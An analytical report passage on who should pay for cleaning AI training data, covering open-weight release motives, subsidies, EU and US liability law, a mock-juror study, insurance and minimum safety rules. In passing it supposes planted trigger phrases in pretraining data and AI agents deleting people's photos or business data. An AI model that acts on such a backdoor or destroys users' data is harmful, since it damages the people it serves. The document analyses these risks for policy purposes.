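Stable Diffusion v1.5 became available again through re-uploads. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is exactly the same file, kept for testing and compatibility, and its page lists 1,098 models fine-tuned from it. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, another copy uploaded by a user called flishh, is labelled as a mirror of the deprecated original.

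It is unclear how much the abuse images contributed to what these models can do. A few thousand pictures among billions may have had little effect, and a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two. More careful data cleaning would have spared the victims a further use of their images but might not have made the models much safer.

The timing of data curation matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A host can replace a faulty model on its own servers, but a developer that has released the weights can only publish a better version, and each fine-tuner must then decide whether to redo its work on that version.

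### Why companies give models away

A company that gives a model away usually expects to gain from it in another way. Alibaba, for example, gives away its Qwen models and charges for hosting and running them on its cloud. Alibaba gains from better data only when fine-tuners use its cloud instead of their own machines or another host. This works like a small revenue share, and it rewards curation that cloud customers notice.

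A chip maker that also publishes open models, such as Nvidia, can profit when people run anyone's model on its chips. It has a strong reason to make its own models fast and capable, but less reason to pay for data filtering that doesn't increase chip sales.

Other companies hope to set a standard. According to theCUBE Research, a model family covering many sizes and uses can become one, because developers can move from small systems to large ones without leaving the family. A company with this aim has to think years ahead, so it should worry about a scandal over its data. But it also wants to appeal to every possible fine-tuner, which is a reason to keep the virology papers in.

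Some releases mainly serve the developer's reputation, which helps with recruitment and, for a public project like Apertus, is nearly the whole purpose. As with commercial models, this favours work on faults that people can trace to the base model. Curation benefits least when a developer wants to weaken a rival by giving away something close to what the rival sells. The model then has to be good and come out soon, and months of testing filters would delay the release.

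These motives can also change. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; current version November 2026) notes that Meta released Llama's parameters through 2025 but did not release those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark. OpenAI moved in the other direction in 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models alongside its paid ones. A company that may soon stop releasing models has little reason to invest in a reputation among fine-tuners.

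OpenAI and the Apertus team both report filtering their open-weight models' data for safety, while Alibaba discloses little. Filtering makes commercial sense for OpenAI because it can reuse filters built for its paid models at little extra cost, and a scandal over a free model could hurt its paid business.

Releasing a model for free can also reduce a developer's legal exposure, since the EU's product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This gives some developers one less reason to spend on curation, though the exemption probably doesn't cover companies that release free models to sell something else.

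### How many models descend from each base

Public counts of derived models give a rough idea of how many people a better base model could help. A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 new ones every day. Alibaba puts the figure at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

A table published by Hugging Face separates the types, though its totals are slightly lower. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a fine-tuner trains while leaving the original parameters unchanged, so training one is a cheap way to fine-tune. The figures below leave out compressed copies and combine Meta's two accounts.

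| Developer of the base model | Fully fine-tuned models | Adapters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 28,908 | 94,320 | 123,228 |
| Google | 32,433 | 38,865 | 71,298 |
| Meta | 33,112 | 14,849 | 47,961 |
| OpenAI | 12,304 | 3,592 | 15,896 |

Qwen's lead comes entirely from adapters. Counting only fully fine-tuned models, Meta and Google are both ahead of it.

Most of these models have hardly any users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of all repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If the same were true of Qwen's descendants, about 1,850 of them would account for nearly all the use.

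Even so, a filter costs little per downstream model. If the $277,000 for filtering Apertus's data for one topic were split among Qwen's descendants, the share would be about $2.25 per model, or $150 if split among only the 1,850 that people use. Experts' wages would add to this, but a company with a real product could easily afford its share. However, Alibaba has no easy way to charge someone who downloaded the model for free.

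### Collecting the money together

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust that would scrape the web, hold the training data and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The trust would check that developers who signed up had trained only on its data. The royalties would go into funds for the people whose work the models are trained on, much as Canada's levy on cassettes and CDs supports Canadian artists.

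The proposal is mainly meant to distribute money and power, but such a trust could also pay for data safety. It could filter its collection once and cover the cost from royalties. No developer could free-ride, because only those that paid would get the data. A 0.1% royalty on $1 billion of revenue would bring in $1 million, about five times the cost of the expert-selected papers and tests for *Deep Ignorance*.

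Developers can already get most of this text for free. Anyone can download Common Crawl, and the largest companies run their own crawlers. The trust would therefore need the backing of a law, or something valuable that developers could not find elsewhere. Chan and colleagues accept that the trust would take considerable political will, and that text written by models could make developers less dependent on it. A percentage of revenue would also raise little from developers who give away open-weight models, so the trust would have to collect from fine-tuners and deployers, of whom there are far more.

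Baack more modestly suggests dedicated intermediaries that would filter Common Crawl continuously and in public. This would address the main weakness of C4 and Pile-CC, whose makers moved on to other work. A filter needs maintenance because what counts as offensive changes over time and differs between countries. But an intermediary that gives its work away needs a donor, as Common Crawl does.

Developers could instead form a club. If ten of them shared a $200,000 bill for expert labels, each would pay $20,000. Keeping the labels private to members would stop others from free-riding and make the filter harder to evade. It would also shut out universities and small companies, unless the club charged them less.

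Shared blocklists are easier to run because they cover material that almost everyone agrees to exclude and that reappears in identical form. LAION suggests mixing many irrelevant hashes into the lists released to dataset builders, so that nobody could use them to find abuse material. The same approach would work for pirated books, at least for exact copies, but it would do little for dangerous biology, which people can express in many ways.

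Openly licensed datasets would clear the rights once for everybody. Builders already use collections such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, but Baack found that most considered such sources too small and too uniform to train a good model, so they added web pages. A dataset's licence can also cover less than it appears to. LAION released its cleaned dataset under a permissive licence, but the dataset contains only links and descriptions, so the licence does not cover the pictures.

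### Who should get a subsidy

A government could pay for part of the work. In Tsoy's market, if the fine-tuners are still collecting their own safety examples, only a subsidy to them makes the final products safer. If they have stopped because the developer covers their whole target, the subsidy should go to the developer.

The earlier example with 20 fine-tuners shows why. The developer collects 25 examples, which are worth 5 to each fine-tuner. Suppose each fine-tuner wants 30 in total, so it collects 25 more. The figures that follow are new calculations from Tsoy's formulas.

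If the government pays half the developer's costs, the developer collects 100 examples, which is the best number for the industry. The subsidy makes up for the half of the saving that fees don't recover. Each fine-tuner then collects only 20 examples, so the products are just as safe as before, and the subsidy's only effect is to remove duplicated work.

If the government instead pays half the fine-tuners' costs, their target rises from 30 to about 42, assuming that accident costs halve when the data doubles. The products become safer, but the developer cuts its own work from 25 examples to about 6 because each one now saves its customers less money. A government that cared only about the safety of the final products might accept this, but it would be paying 20 firms to do extra work that one firm could do more cheaply.

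In a market with so many fine-tuners that they have stopped collecting data, paying half the developer's costs would raise final safety by about a quarter, while a small subsidy to the fine-tuners would have no effect.

These results assume that the developer charges for access. A developer that gives the model away and gains nothing from safer products won't collect any examples unless the government pays the full cost, because even a 90% subsidy would leave it with a loss. Full funding could still be worthwhile, since in the same example a grant for 99 examples would save the 20 fine-tuners 180 examples between them. Public funding of Apertus worked roughly like this, except that it paid for the whole model. A partial subsidy might be enough for a company like Alibaba, which earns something from hosting.

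Subsidising the use of AI is riskier. Xu and colleagues model a developer that sets a licence fee and decides what information, tools and rights to release, and a deployer that adapts the AI model. Over time the deployer gets better at working with that model, which makes it less likely to switch when a competitor arrives. In their analysis, a small subsidy for each use can benefit everyone. But it can also lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and release less, so that the deployer pays more than before and does less work on the product. Paying for a specified piece of curation avoids this problem, provided the government can check that the developer did the work.

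### When forced openness backfires

Governments could also require developers to be more open. This would help fine-tuners adapt a model and might help outsiders find faults in its data, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. In Xu and colleagues' model, requiring full openness often helps or does no harm, but it can backfire when a developer has been keeping its fee low to attract a deployer, hoping the deployer will learn its model well and stay.

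Full openness also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt, because the deployer can reuse published tools and settings. If the developer then expects to lose the deployer, it has no reason to keep the fee low and charges as much as it can while the deployer is still a customer. The deployer, in turn, spends less on adapting the model. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if this early loss is greater than the later gain from cheaper switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models, because the developer then finds it harder to keep the deployer even without the openness requirement.

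This analysis holds the quality of the base model fixed, so it can't show whether forced openness would lead to cleaner data. The trap also depends on a licence fee that the developer can raise, so it is a concern mainly for hosted models, and much less for models that are already free to download.

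## Liability for harm that starts in the training data

Liability makes a firm pay after it has caused harm, whereas a subsidy funds curation beforehand. A firm that expects to be held liable has a reason to prevent the harm. Liability can also protect people who never bought anything from the supply chain, such as the patients in the sepsis example. How much it improves training data depends on which firm has to pay and whether anyone can prove where the fault began.

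### Who pays, and how much

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's formula, which treats leaving out a precaution as careless if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, a firm pays however careful it was. Modern product liability mixes the two, because the maker pays without proof of carelessness, but only if the product was defective.

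Other rules determine who pays when several parties share the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the remaining $99,000 from the rich defendant, who can then try to recover most of it from the other. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim gets $1,000 if the poorer one has no money.

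### Three economists' answers

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) uses the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's fields. Four steers destroy $10 worth of crops a year, and a fence costs $9 a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, the rancher pays for the fence. If not, the farmer pays for it, because $9 is less than $10. The fence goes up either way, and the liability rule determines only who pays. This assumes that the two can bargain at no cost, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". It is especially unrealistic when a base model has thousands of fine-tuners and nobody can identify the victims in advance.

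In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. When bargaining is difficult, this usually means putting liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to weigh the cost of prevention against the cost of accidents, and to act on the answer. With training data, often neither firm is well placed to do this, because only the developer knows what is in the data and only the fine-tuner knows what the product will do.

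Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules when only the injurer can prevent accidents. Both rules lead the injurer to take proper care, if courts set the standard correctly. They differ in who pays for the harm that remains. Suppose a developer filters its data well, but publishing the model would still cause $3 million of expected harm and earn the developer only $2 million. The developer would publish under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing, but not under strict liability, because it would have to pay for the harm. Negligence also requires a court to decide how much curation is reasonable, and the industry has no agreed standard.

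### One filter or ten repairs

Suppose a developer has ten fine-tuners. The developer could filter its training data for $12 million, or each fine-tuner could repair its own copy of the model for $2 million. Either measure would prevent an expected $3 million of harm to outsiders per fine-tuner, or $30 million in all. The filter is the best choice because ten repairs would cost $20 million.

If only the fine-tuners are liable, each one compares a $2 million repair with $3 million of expected damages and makes the repair. The outsiders are safe, but the industry spends $8 million more than it needs to. If only the developer is liable, it compares a $12 million filter with $30 million of expected damages and buys the filter.

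Splitting liability between the developer and the fine-tuners can be worse than putting it all on either one. Let s be the developer's share. The developer filters the data if 30s is more than 12, so its share must be above 40%. A fine-tuner repairs its copy if 3(1 − s) is more than 2, so the developer's share must be below one third. If the developer's share is between one third and 40%, neither the developer nor the fine-tuners have enough at stake to act.

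| Who is liable | What happens without bargaining | Prevention plus remaining harm | What bargaining could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | $30 million | Little, because the victims are scattered |
| Fine-tuners only | Ten repairs | $20 million | The fine-tuners could pay for the filter together |
| Developer only | Filter | $12 million | Nothing to improve |
| Both, developer's share 20% | Ten repairs | $20 million | The fine-tuners could pay most of the filter's cost |
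| Both, developer's share 37% | Nothing | $30 million | One fine-tuner could add the missing $0.9 million |
| Both, developer's share 50% | Filter | $12 million | Nothing to improve |

Negligence gives the same results in this example, provided a court would consider both the missing filter and the missing repair careless.

Bargaining is easiest in the 37% case. The developer expects to pay $11.1 million in damages, so it needs only another $0.9 million to make the filter worthwhile. Each fine-tuner expects to pay $1.89 million, so any one of them would gain by contributing the $0.9 million alone. When the fine-tuners bear all the liability, they have to raise the full $12 million. Any seven of them could do this and still save money, so each has a reason to hope it will be one of the three that don't pay. A developer that hosts its model could solve this by offering the filtered version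 only to customers who pay for it, but a developer that publishes its parameters could not.

Sometimes the fine-tuners should be liable instead of the developer. With only three fine-tuners, the expected harm is $9 million, three repairs cost $6 million and the filter still costs $12 million. A developer that bears all the liability would pay damages instead of buying the filter, and the fine-tuners would have no reason to make repairs. Making the fine-tuners liable would save $3 million, unless the developer could pay them to make the repairs.

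### When a liable firm can't pay

Liability does little to influence a firm that would go bankrupt before paying. Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the $3 million of expected harm per fine-tuner in the example is a 1% chance of a $300 million accident, and each fine-tuner has assets of $100 million. A fine-tuner can lose at most $100 million, so its expected payment is $1 million and it won't spend $2 million on a repair.

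The choice between proportionate and joint liability here determines whether the developer buys the filter. If a court assigns 20% of the fault to the developer and makes each side pay only its own share, the developer expects to pay $6 million across the ten products, half the price of the filter. Nobody buys it, and after an accident the fine-tuner goes bankrupt, leaving $140 million of the $300 million loss uncompensated. Under joint and several liability, the developer must also cover that $140 million. This raises its bill to $200 million per accident and its expected cost to $20 million, so it buys the filter.

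The disadvantage is that the developer also becomes liable for faults that only the fine-tuner could have prevented. The developer might respond by refusing to serve small firms or by requiring them to carry insurance.

### Passing the cost on

Tsoy extends the market model by making the developer liable for accidents and finds that it hardly matters how the law divides a given amount of liability between developer and fine-tuner. Suppose a fine-tuner used to pay $100 per accident and a new law moves $40 of this to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the expected cost, which equals what the fine-tuner saves, so profits and safety investment do not change.

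This resembles Coase's result and also depends on successful bargaining. Tsoy derives it for a developer that charges per use and negotiates its fee together with the amount of safety work the fine-tuner will do. The derivation assumes that the firms are alike, accident costs are small compared with the rest of their business, and nobody goes bankrupt. The outcome that stays the same when the law changes isn't the best one. In the earlier example with 20 fine-tuners and per-use fees, the developer collects about 15 safety examples whoever is liable, although 100 would be best for the industry.

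Adding new liability is different from dividing up existing liability, and it can raise or lower safety investment. Better training reduces some of the new cost, which makes safety work more worthwhile. The rest is unavoidable, so it reduces sales and leaves less reason to invest. In Tsoy's formulas the two effects multiply. If new liability raises the avoidable cost of accidents by half and the unavoidable part cuts the firms' margin by 20%, the incentive to invest becomes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times its old level. If the margin falls by 40% instead, the incentive drops to 0.9 times its old level. Fine-tuners that were aiming for 30 examples would then aim for about 33 or 28, respectively, assuming that accident costs halve when the data doubles.

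The same formulas imply that new liability doesn't change how many examples the developer collects as long as fine-tuners are still adding their own. In that case, an upstream example only saves fine-tuners from collecting more, and that saving is the same whatever an accident costs. Making the developer liable changes the fine-tuners' work instead. The developer responds directly only when its examples already cover the whole target, or when fine-tuners can't repair the fault.

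The developer of a free model also cannot pass on the cost, because it has no fee to raise. It must pay the damages, clean the data or stop releasing the model. In the ten-fine-tuner example, a liable developer that gained only $10 million from the release would withdraw the model rather than buy the $12 million filter, even if the fine-tuners' products were worth far more than $12 million.

The result also does not apply when people outside the supply chain have been bearing the harm themselves. Making a developer pay for that harm creates a liability that nobody in the chain had before, and it is meant to change the developer's behaviour. It can do so only if somebody sues, which is unlikely when each victim loses only a little or never learns that a base model was involved.

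### Proving where the fault began

Someone who wants the developer to pay has to connect the harm to the training data. Lawyers usually start with a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. For a fine-tuned model, the answer can be awkward.

In an invented example, a medical chatbot gives ten dangerous answers per million conversations. It would give two if its pretraining data were clean, two if it had not been fine-tuned, and one if both were true. Removing either cause would prevent eight of the ten dangerous answers, so each firm can blame the other for most of the harm. These reductions add up to more than ten because the two causes reinforce each other. A court can divide the fault equally or weight it on other grounds, but the figures alone do not determine the shares.

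Even these figures would be hard to obtain. Testing the base model is cheap if its parameters are public, but a good result doesn't rule out the developer's responsibility, since fine-tuning can bring out a fault that was already there. Finding out how the model would have behaved with cleaner training data requires pretraining another model on that data. This would cost around $50,000 for a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, but it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, which is more than almost any claim is worth.

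Some faults are easier to trace. If an attacker's trigger phrase appears in 250 pretraining documents and nowhere in the fine-tuner's data, the source is fairly clear. Changing the fine-tuning data may also help locate a fault. In Baksi and colleagues' work on toxic comments, deleting the word "gay" from the fine-tuning data helped only in a model that had not been pretrained, which suggests that the fault was inherited from pretraining. Searching for a trigger phrase requires access to the pretraining data, which the developer usually controls.

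### Europe's new product liability law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, even when customers use them over the internet. Information is not a product, however, so a company that sells only a text dataset may well fall outside the law.

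The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's maker built it into the product and it made the product defective. A base model inside a fine-tuner's product fits this description well, though no article names base models. The injured person can claim the full amount from either firm, and no contract can remove that right. A maker is still liable for a defective product that comes with a long list of warnings.

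The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. Many harms that begin in training data fall outside these categories.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
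|---|---|
| A hospital patient gets treatment too late because a model missed signs of sepsis | Yes, if the product was defective |
| A planted trigger makes an assistant delete someone's family photos | Yes, if the photos can't be recovered for free |
| A mistranslated letter makes a resident miss a deadline and lose a benefit | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A model reveals someone's bank details | No, because privacy breaches fall under other laws |
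| A hiring tool discriminates | No |
| A developer trains on a novel without permission | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents: a company that sells one under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, including some that the product rules leave out. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of discrimination or purely financial loss therefore still depend on other EU laws and on each country's ordinary liability rules.

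### Whether fine-tuning makes a new product

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. Where it doesn't, a substantial change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create or increase a danger.

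This test fits base models awkwardly because their developers expect people to fine-tune them. A developer who assessed the risks thoroughly would foresee many changes, which would make those changes harder to call substantial. A developer could therefore try to move responsibility downstream by anticipating fewer changes in its risk assessment. But the fine-tuner is usually liable anyway because it makes the final product, so the test mostly affects how much responsibility stays with the developer.

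A modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect is in a part of the product it did not affect. A fine-tuner that trained only an adapter could point out that the original parameters are unchanged. A firm that adjusted every parameter would have more trouble identifying an unaffected part, even if the fault came from the pretraining data.

The developer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the model, or that the defect came from the design of the fine-tuner's product. A third defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This might cover an undetectable planted trigger, but it is unlikely to cover a dataset that nobody checked against existing blocklists. The first defence is weaker for a developer that hosts a model and can still update it, because the developer remains responsible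 for defects in later updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

### Evidence, recourse and free software

The directive makes it much easier for victims to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may have to create documents by compiling or sorting what it has, so a court could presumably order a developer to search its training data for a particular phrase. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. In technically complex cases, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example.

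The victim does not have to show whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused the harm, since both firms may owe the full amount. The distinction can matter when one firm has paid and wants the other to contribute. National law governs those claims, and the directive's rules that make proof easier are written for injured people. A fine-tuner that has compensated a patient may therefore have to prove a fault in pretraining data that it has never seen and that the other firm holds. This could leave much of the cost with the fine-tuner.

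A fine-tuner can also agree to give up its right to recover money from the supplier of a defective software component. The directive expressly upholds such an agreement if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Large base-model developers are too big to qualify, so whether similar terms protect them depends on national law.

The exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity protects only the software's makers. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If Artificialy sold a translation product based on Apertus in Italy, for example, it would probably be liable for defects in the base model and unable to recover anything from the Swiss universities under these rules. The exemption encourages public-spirited releases, but it removes liability from the only party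 that could have cleaned the data. The fine-tuner would have to choose its base model carefully, and with Apertus it could at least check the documentation.

### Late national laws

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to a European Parliament summary. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that from that date the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems, and consumers can claim for lost data. Austria is late, as its draft was open for comment until 12 November but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

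The delay matters because a person generally can't rely directly on an EU directive in a lawsuit against a private company. Until Austria passes its new law, Austrian courts have to apply the old one, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

### Colorado and the rest of the United States

Colorado's SB 26-189 divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. It applies in discrimination cases when an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone. The law also limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, and it voids some indemnities, which are promises by one firm to cover another's losses. It takes effect in January 2027 and replaces the state's earlier AI Act.

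Colorado therefore addresses a harm that the EU directive leaves out, but its rule depends on evidence about how much of the harm each party caused. If bias in a hiring tool comes partly from web text and partly from a company's old hiring records, someone has to decide what percentage came from each. In the ten-fine-tuner example, raising the developer's share from 37% to 50% is enough to make the filter worth buying. The limit to intended uses could also matter a great deal for general-purpose models, because a developer whose terms exclude hiring decisions would have a strong argument that the deployer should bear the whole loss.

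US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or missing warnings. A deployer that substantially changed a system could be liable as a developer. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that no US jurisdiction had enacted strict liability for AI products.

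There is little case law on developers whose models end up in other companies' products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead, and allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component because the mother alleged that Google had helped build its models into the service. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on Google's responsibility. The case was also about the design of the service, and the court did not have to trace any harm to particular training data.

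### How mock jurors divided the blame

American juries often decide what percentage of the fault each party bears. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the US through the survey site Prolific to act as jurors, and asked each to judge two of four invented accidents. In one, a confidential manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data.

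The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

In 71 of 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Part of this was arithmetic, because everyone's percentage rises when one party drops out. But the victim or user got more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

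Three participants began with the same division for the leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell from its original 40%. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under the first participant's final division and $75,000 under the third's.

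In a final round, participants learned how their percentages would determine compensation. Some were told about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim who is 50% at fault, to test whether they would change their percentages to avoid a harsh result. Only 10 of 258 judgements under such rules crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of results on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

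Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could safely apply joint and several liability to companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would help victims when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not in the 23 judgements where the AI's blame went only to the victim.

The experiment provides less evidence about upstream firms, because no case had a separate base-model developer. The researchers expect a developer and a deployer to settle such matters by contract. Several participants called the deployer "the developer", which suggests that jurors might not readily distinguish the two. The participants also worked alone online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors.

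### What insurers can add

Liability insurance makes sure that victims get paid, and it can preserve firms' incentive to be careful if careful firms pay lower premiums. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that policies written specifically for AI liability appeared in 2025 and 2026, with limits of tens of millions of dollars per organisation, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

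Bauer's model concerns professional firms, such as radiology groups, that use AI and promise to pay if they miss its mistakes. Skilled firms expect to pay less often, so a large promise can show clients that a firm is skilled. But if an insurer backs the promise without ever examining the firm, the insurance doesn't widen the range of jobs for which the promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones. Suppose the firm has $1 million of its own, the insurer provides $10 million, and the insurer sets premiums 20% above the expected cost. By Bauer's formula, only $1 million counts as a signal if the insurer never checks the firm, but $7 million counts if its checks reveal the firm's skill half the time.

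The same reasoning could apply to data curation. An insurer that inspected a developer's filters and records would give the developer a reason to improve them, and fine-tuners could learn from the policy's terms about curation they can't inspect themselves. Neither benefit would follow if the insurer charged every developer the same premium. An insurer that did inspect would face the same difficulties as any auditor, especially with rare faults and planted triggers.

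Insurers that cover many fine-tuners also face the problem that these customers may share a base model. Insurance normally works because losses are independent and average out over many customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that selling more policies cannot remove the risk of a fault common to all customers. Suppose each policy costs an insurer $1 million in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance that a fault in the shared model raises this to $100 million. The average cost per policy is about $2 million, and its standard deviation stays near $10 million however many policies the insurer sells. The paper's remedies are limits on cover, exclusions, reinsurance or a government backstop. Limits and exclusions would leave fine-tuners exposed to the faults they inherit from upstream, which they can do least about.

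## Minimum safety rules for developers and fine-tuners

Unlike liability, a minimum safety rule requires a firm to reach a set level of safety before it can sell its product. Lawmakers can set this floor for the base-model developer, the fine-tuner or both. Their choice affects both who pays and how safe the product is. In one economic model, a badly placed floor makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

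### A floor for the fine-tuner alone

Laufer and colleagues add a regulator to their game, in which a developer and then a fine-tuner improve a product and share the revenue. Suppose the revenue and cost factors all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without rules, the developer brings the model to a safety level of 0.25, the fine-tuner raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Suppose a law requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the law changes what happens if the developer stops working on safety. Without the law, the product would end up at 0.25, because the fine-tuner adds 0.25 whatever it inherits. The developer would save 0.0625 in costs and lose 0.125 in revenue, so it keeps working on safety. With the law, the fine-tuner has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The developer still saves 0.0625 but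 loses only 0.005 in revenue, so it cuts its safety work to zero.

Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the fine-tuner's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business.

Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring. They prove that, with these kinds of costs and revenue, some floor below the unregulated safety level always backfires if both firms share the revenue. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the product ends up exactly at the floor. A floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more in revenue than it saved in costs.

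The same formulas give a wider range of floors that backfire when there are many fine-tuners. In the earlier example with ten fine-tuners and a developer that gets 20% of the revenue, the products reach a safety level of 1.4 without regulation, and any floor between about 0.9 and 1.4 backfires. With a floor of 1.3, the developer would cut its own safety level from 1 to 0.28, and each fine-tuner's profit would fall from 0.96 to zero.

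These figures are for a fixed revenue share. In the paper's own version of the 0.49 example, the firms choose a new share after they learn of the law. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does nearly as much safety work as before, but the product still stops at 0.49 and the fine-tuner earns nothing.

The paper also simulates a game in which the firms work on both safety and performance. When the floor applies only to the fine-tuner, the developer works only on performance and leaves safety to the fine-tuner. A real developer could similarly spend its data budget on more text instead of cleaner text.

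### Floors for both firms

The table compares different floors, with the revenue always split equally. The rows with a single strict floor are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Floor | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
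| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If only the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5, the fine-tuner gets a safer model for free and adds its usual 0.25. If only the fine-tuner has to reach 1, the developer does just enough safety work to keep the fine-tuner in the market. Both rules make the product safer, but each takes profit from the regulated firm and gives some of it to the other.

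With safety floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the fine-tuner, both firms earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is as safe as it would be if one company owned both. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device because it makes the fine-tuner keep a promise it would otherwise break, so the developer can do its part knowing the fine-tuner will too. Together the firms would pay up to 0.125 for such a law, the amount it adds to their combined profits.

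The regulator does not have to find the ideal floors immediately. Floors of 0.3 and 0.6 would raise each firm's profit to 0.21, and the paper proves that a small enough step of this kind always benefits both firms in this game. But floors that are too high can stop the product from being made. If the developer had to reach 0.8 and the final product 1, the developer would lose money and would not release the model.

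### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules never lower safety in a market with many fine-tuners, whether the rules apply to the developer or the fine-tuners. In the earlier example with 20 fine-tuners and a target of 30, the developer's 25 examples count as 5 for each fine-tuner, which collects the other 25 itself.

A law that requires finished products to reach a safety level of 28 changes nothing. If the law requires 40, each fine-tuner collects 35 examples and the developer still collects 25. The developer shares the cost because the model is now worth less to fine-tuners, who negotiate lower fees.

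In this model, a legal minimum for the developer often makes safety cheaper without increasing it. If the law requires the developer to collect 100 examples, the products' safety stays at 30 and the industry saves the cost of 25 examples, just as it would if a subsidy led the developer to collect that many. But without a subsidy, the developer recovers only half of the fine-tuners' savings through its fees, so it is worse off by the cost of 25 examples. The law would have to require more than 900 upstream examples to make the products safer, and Tsoy warns that a very strict rule could drive the developer out of the market.

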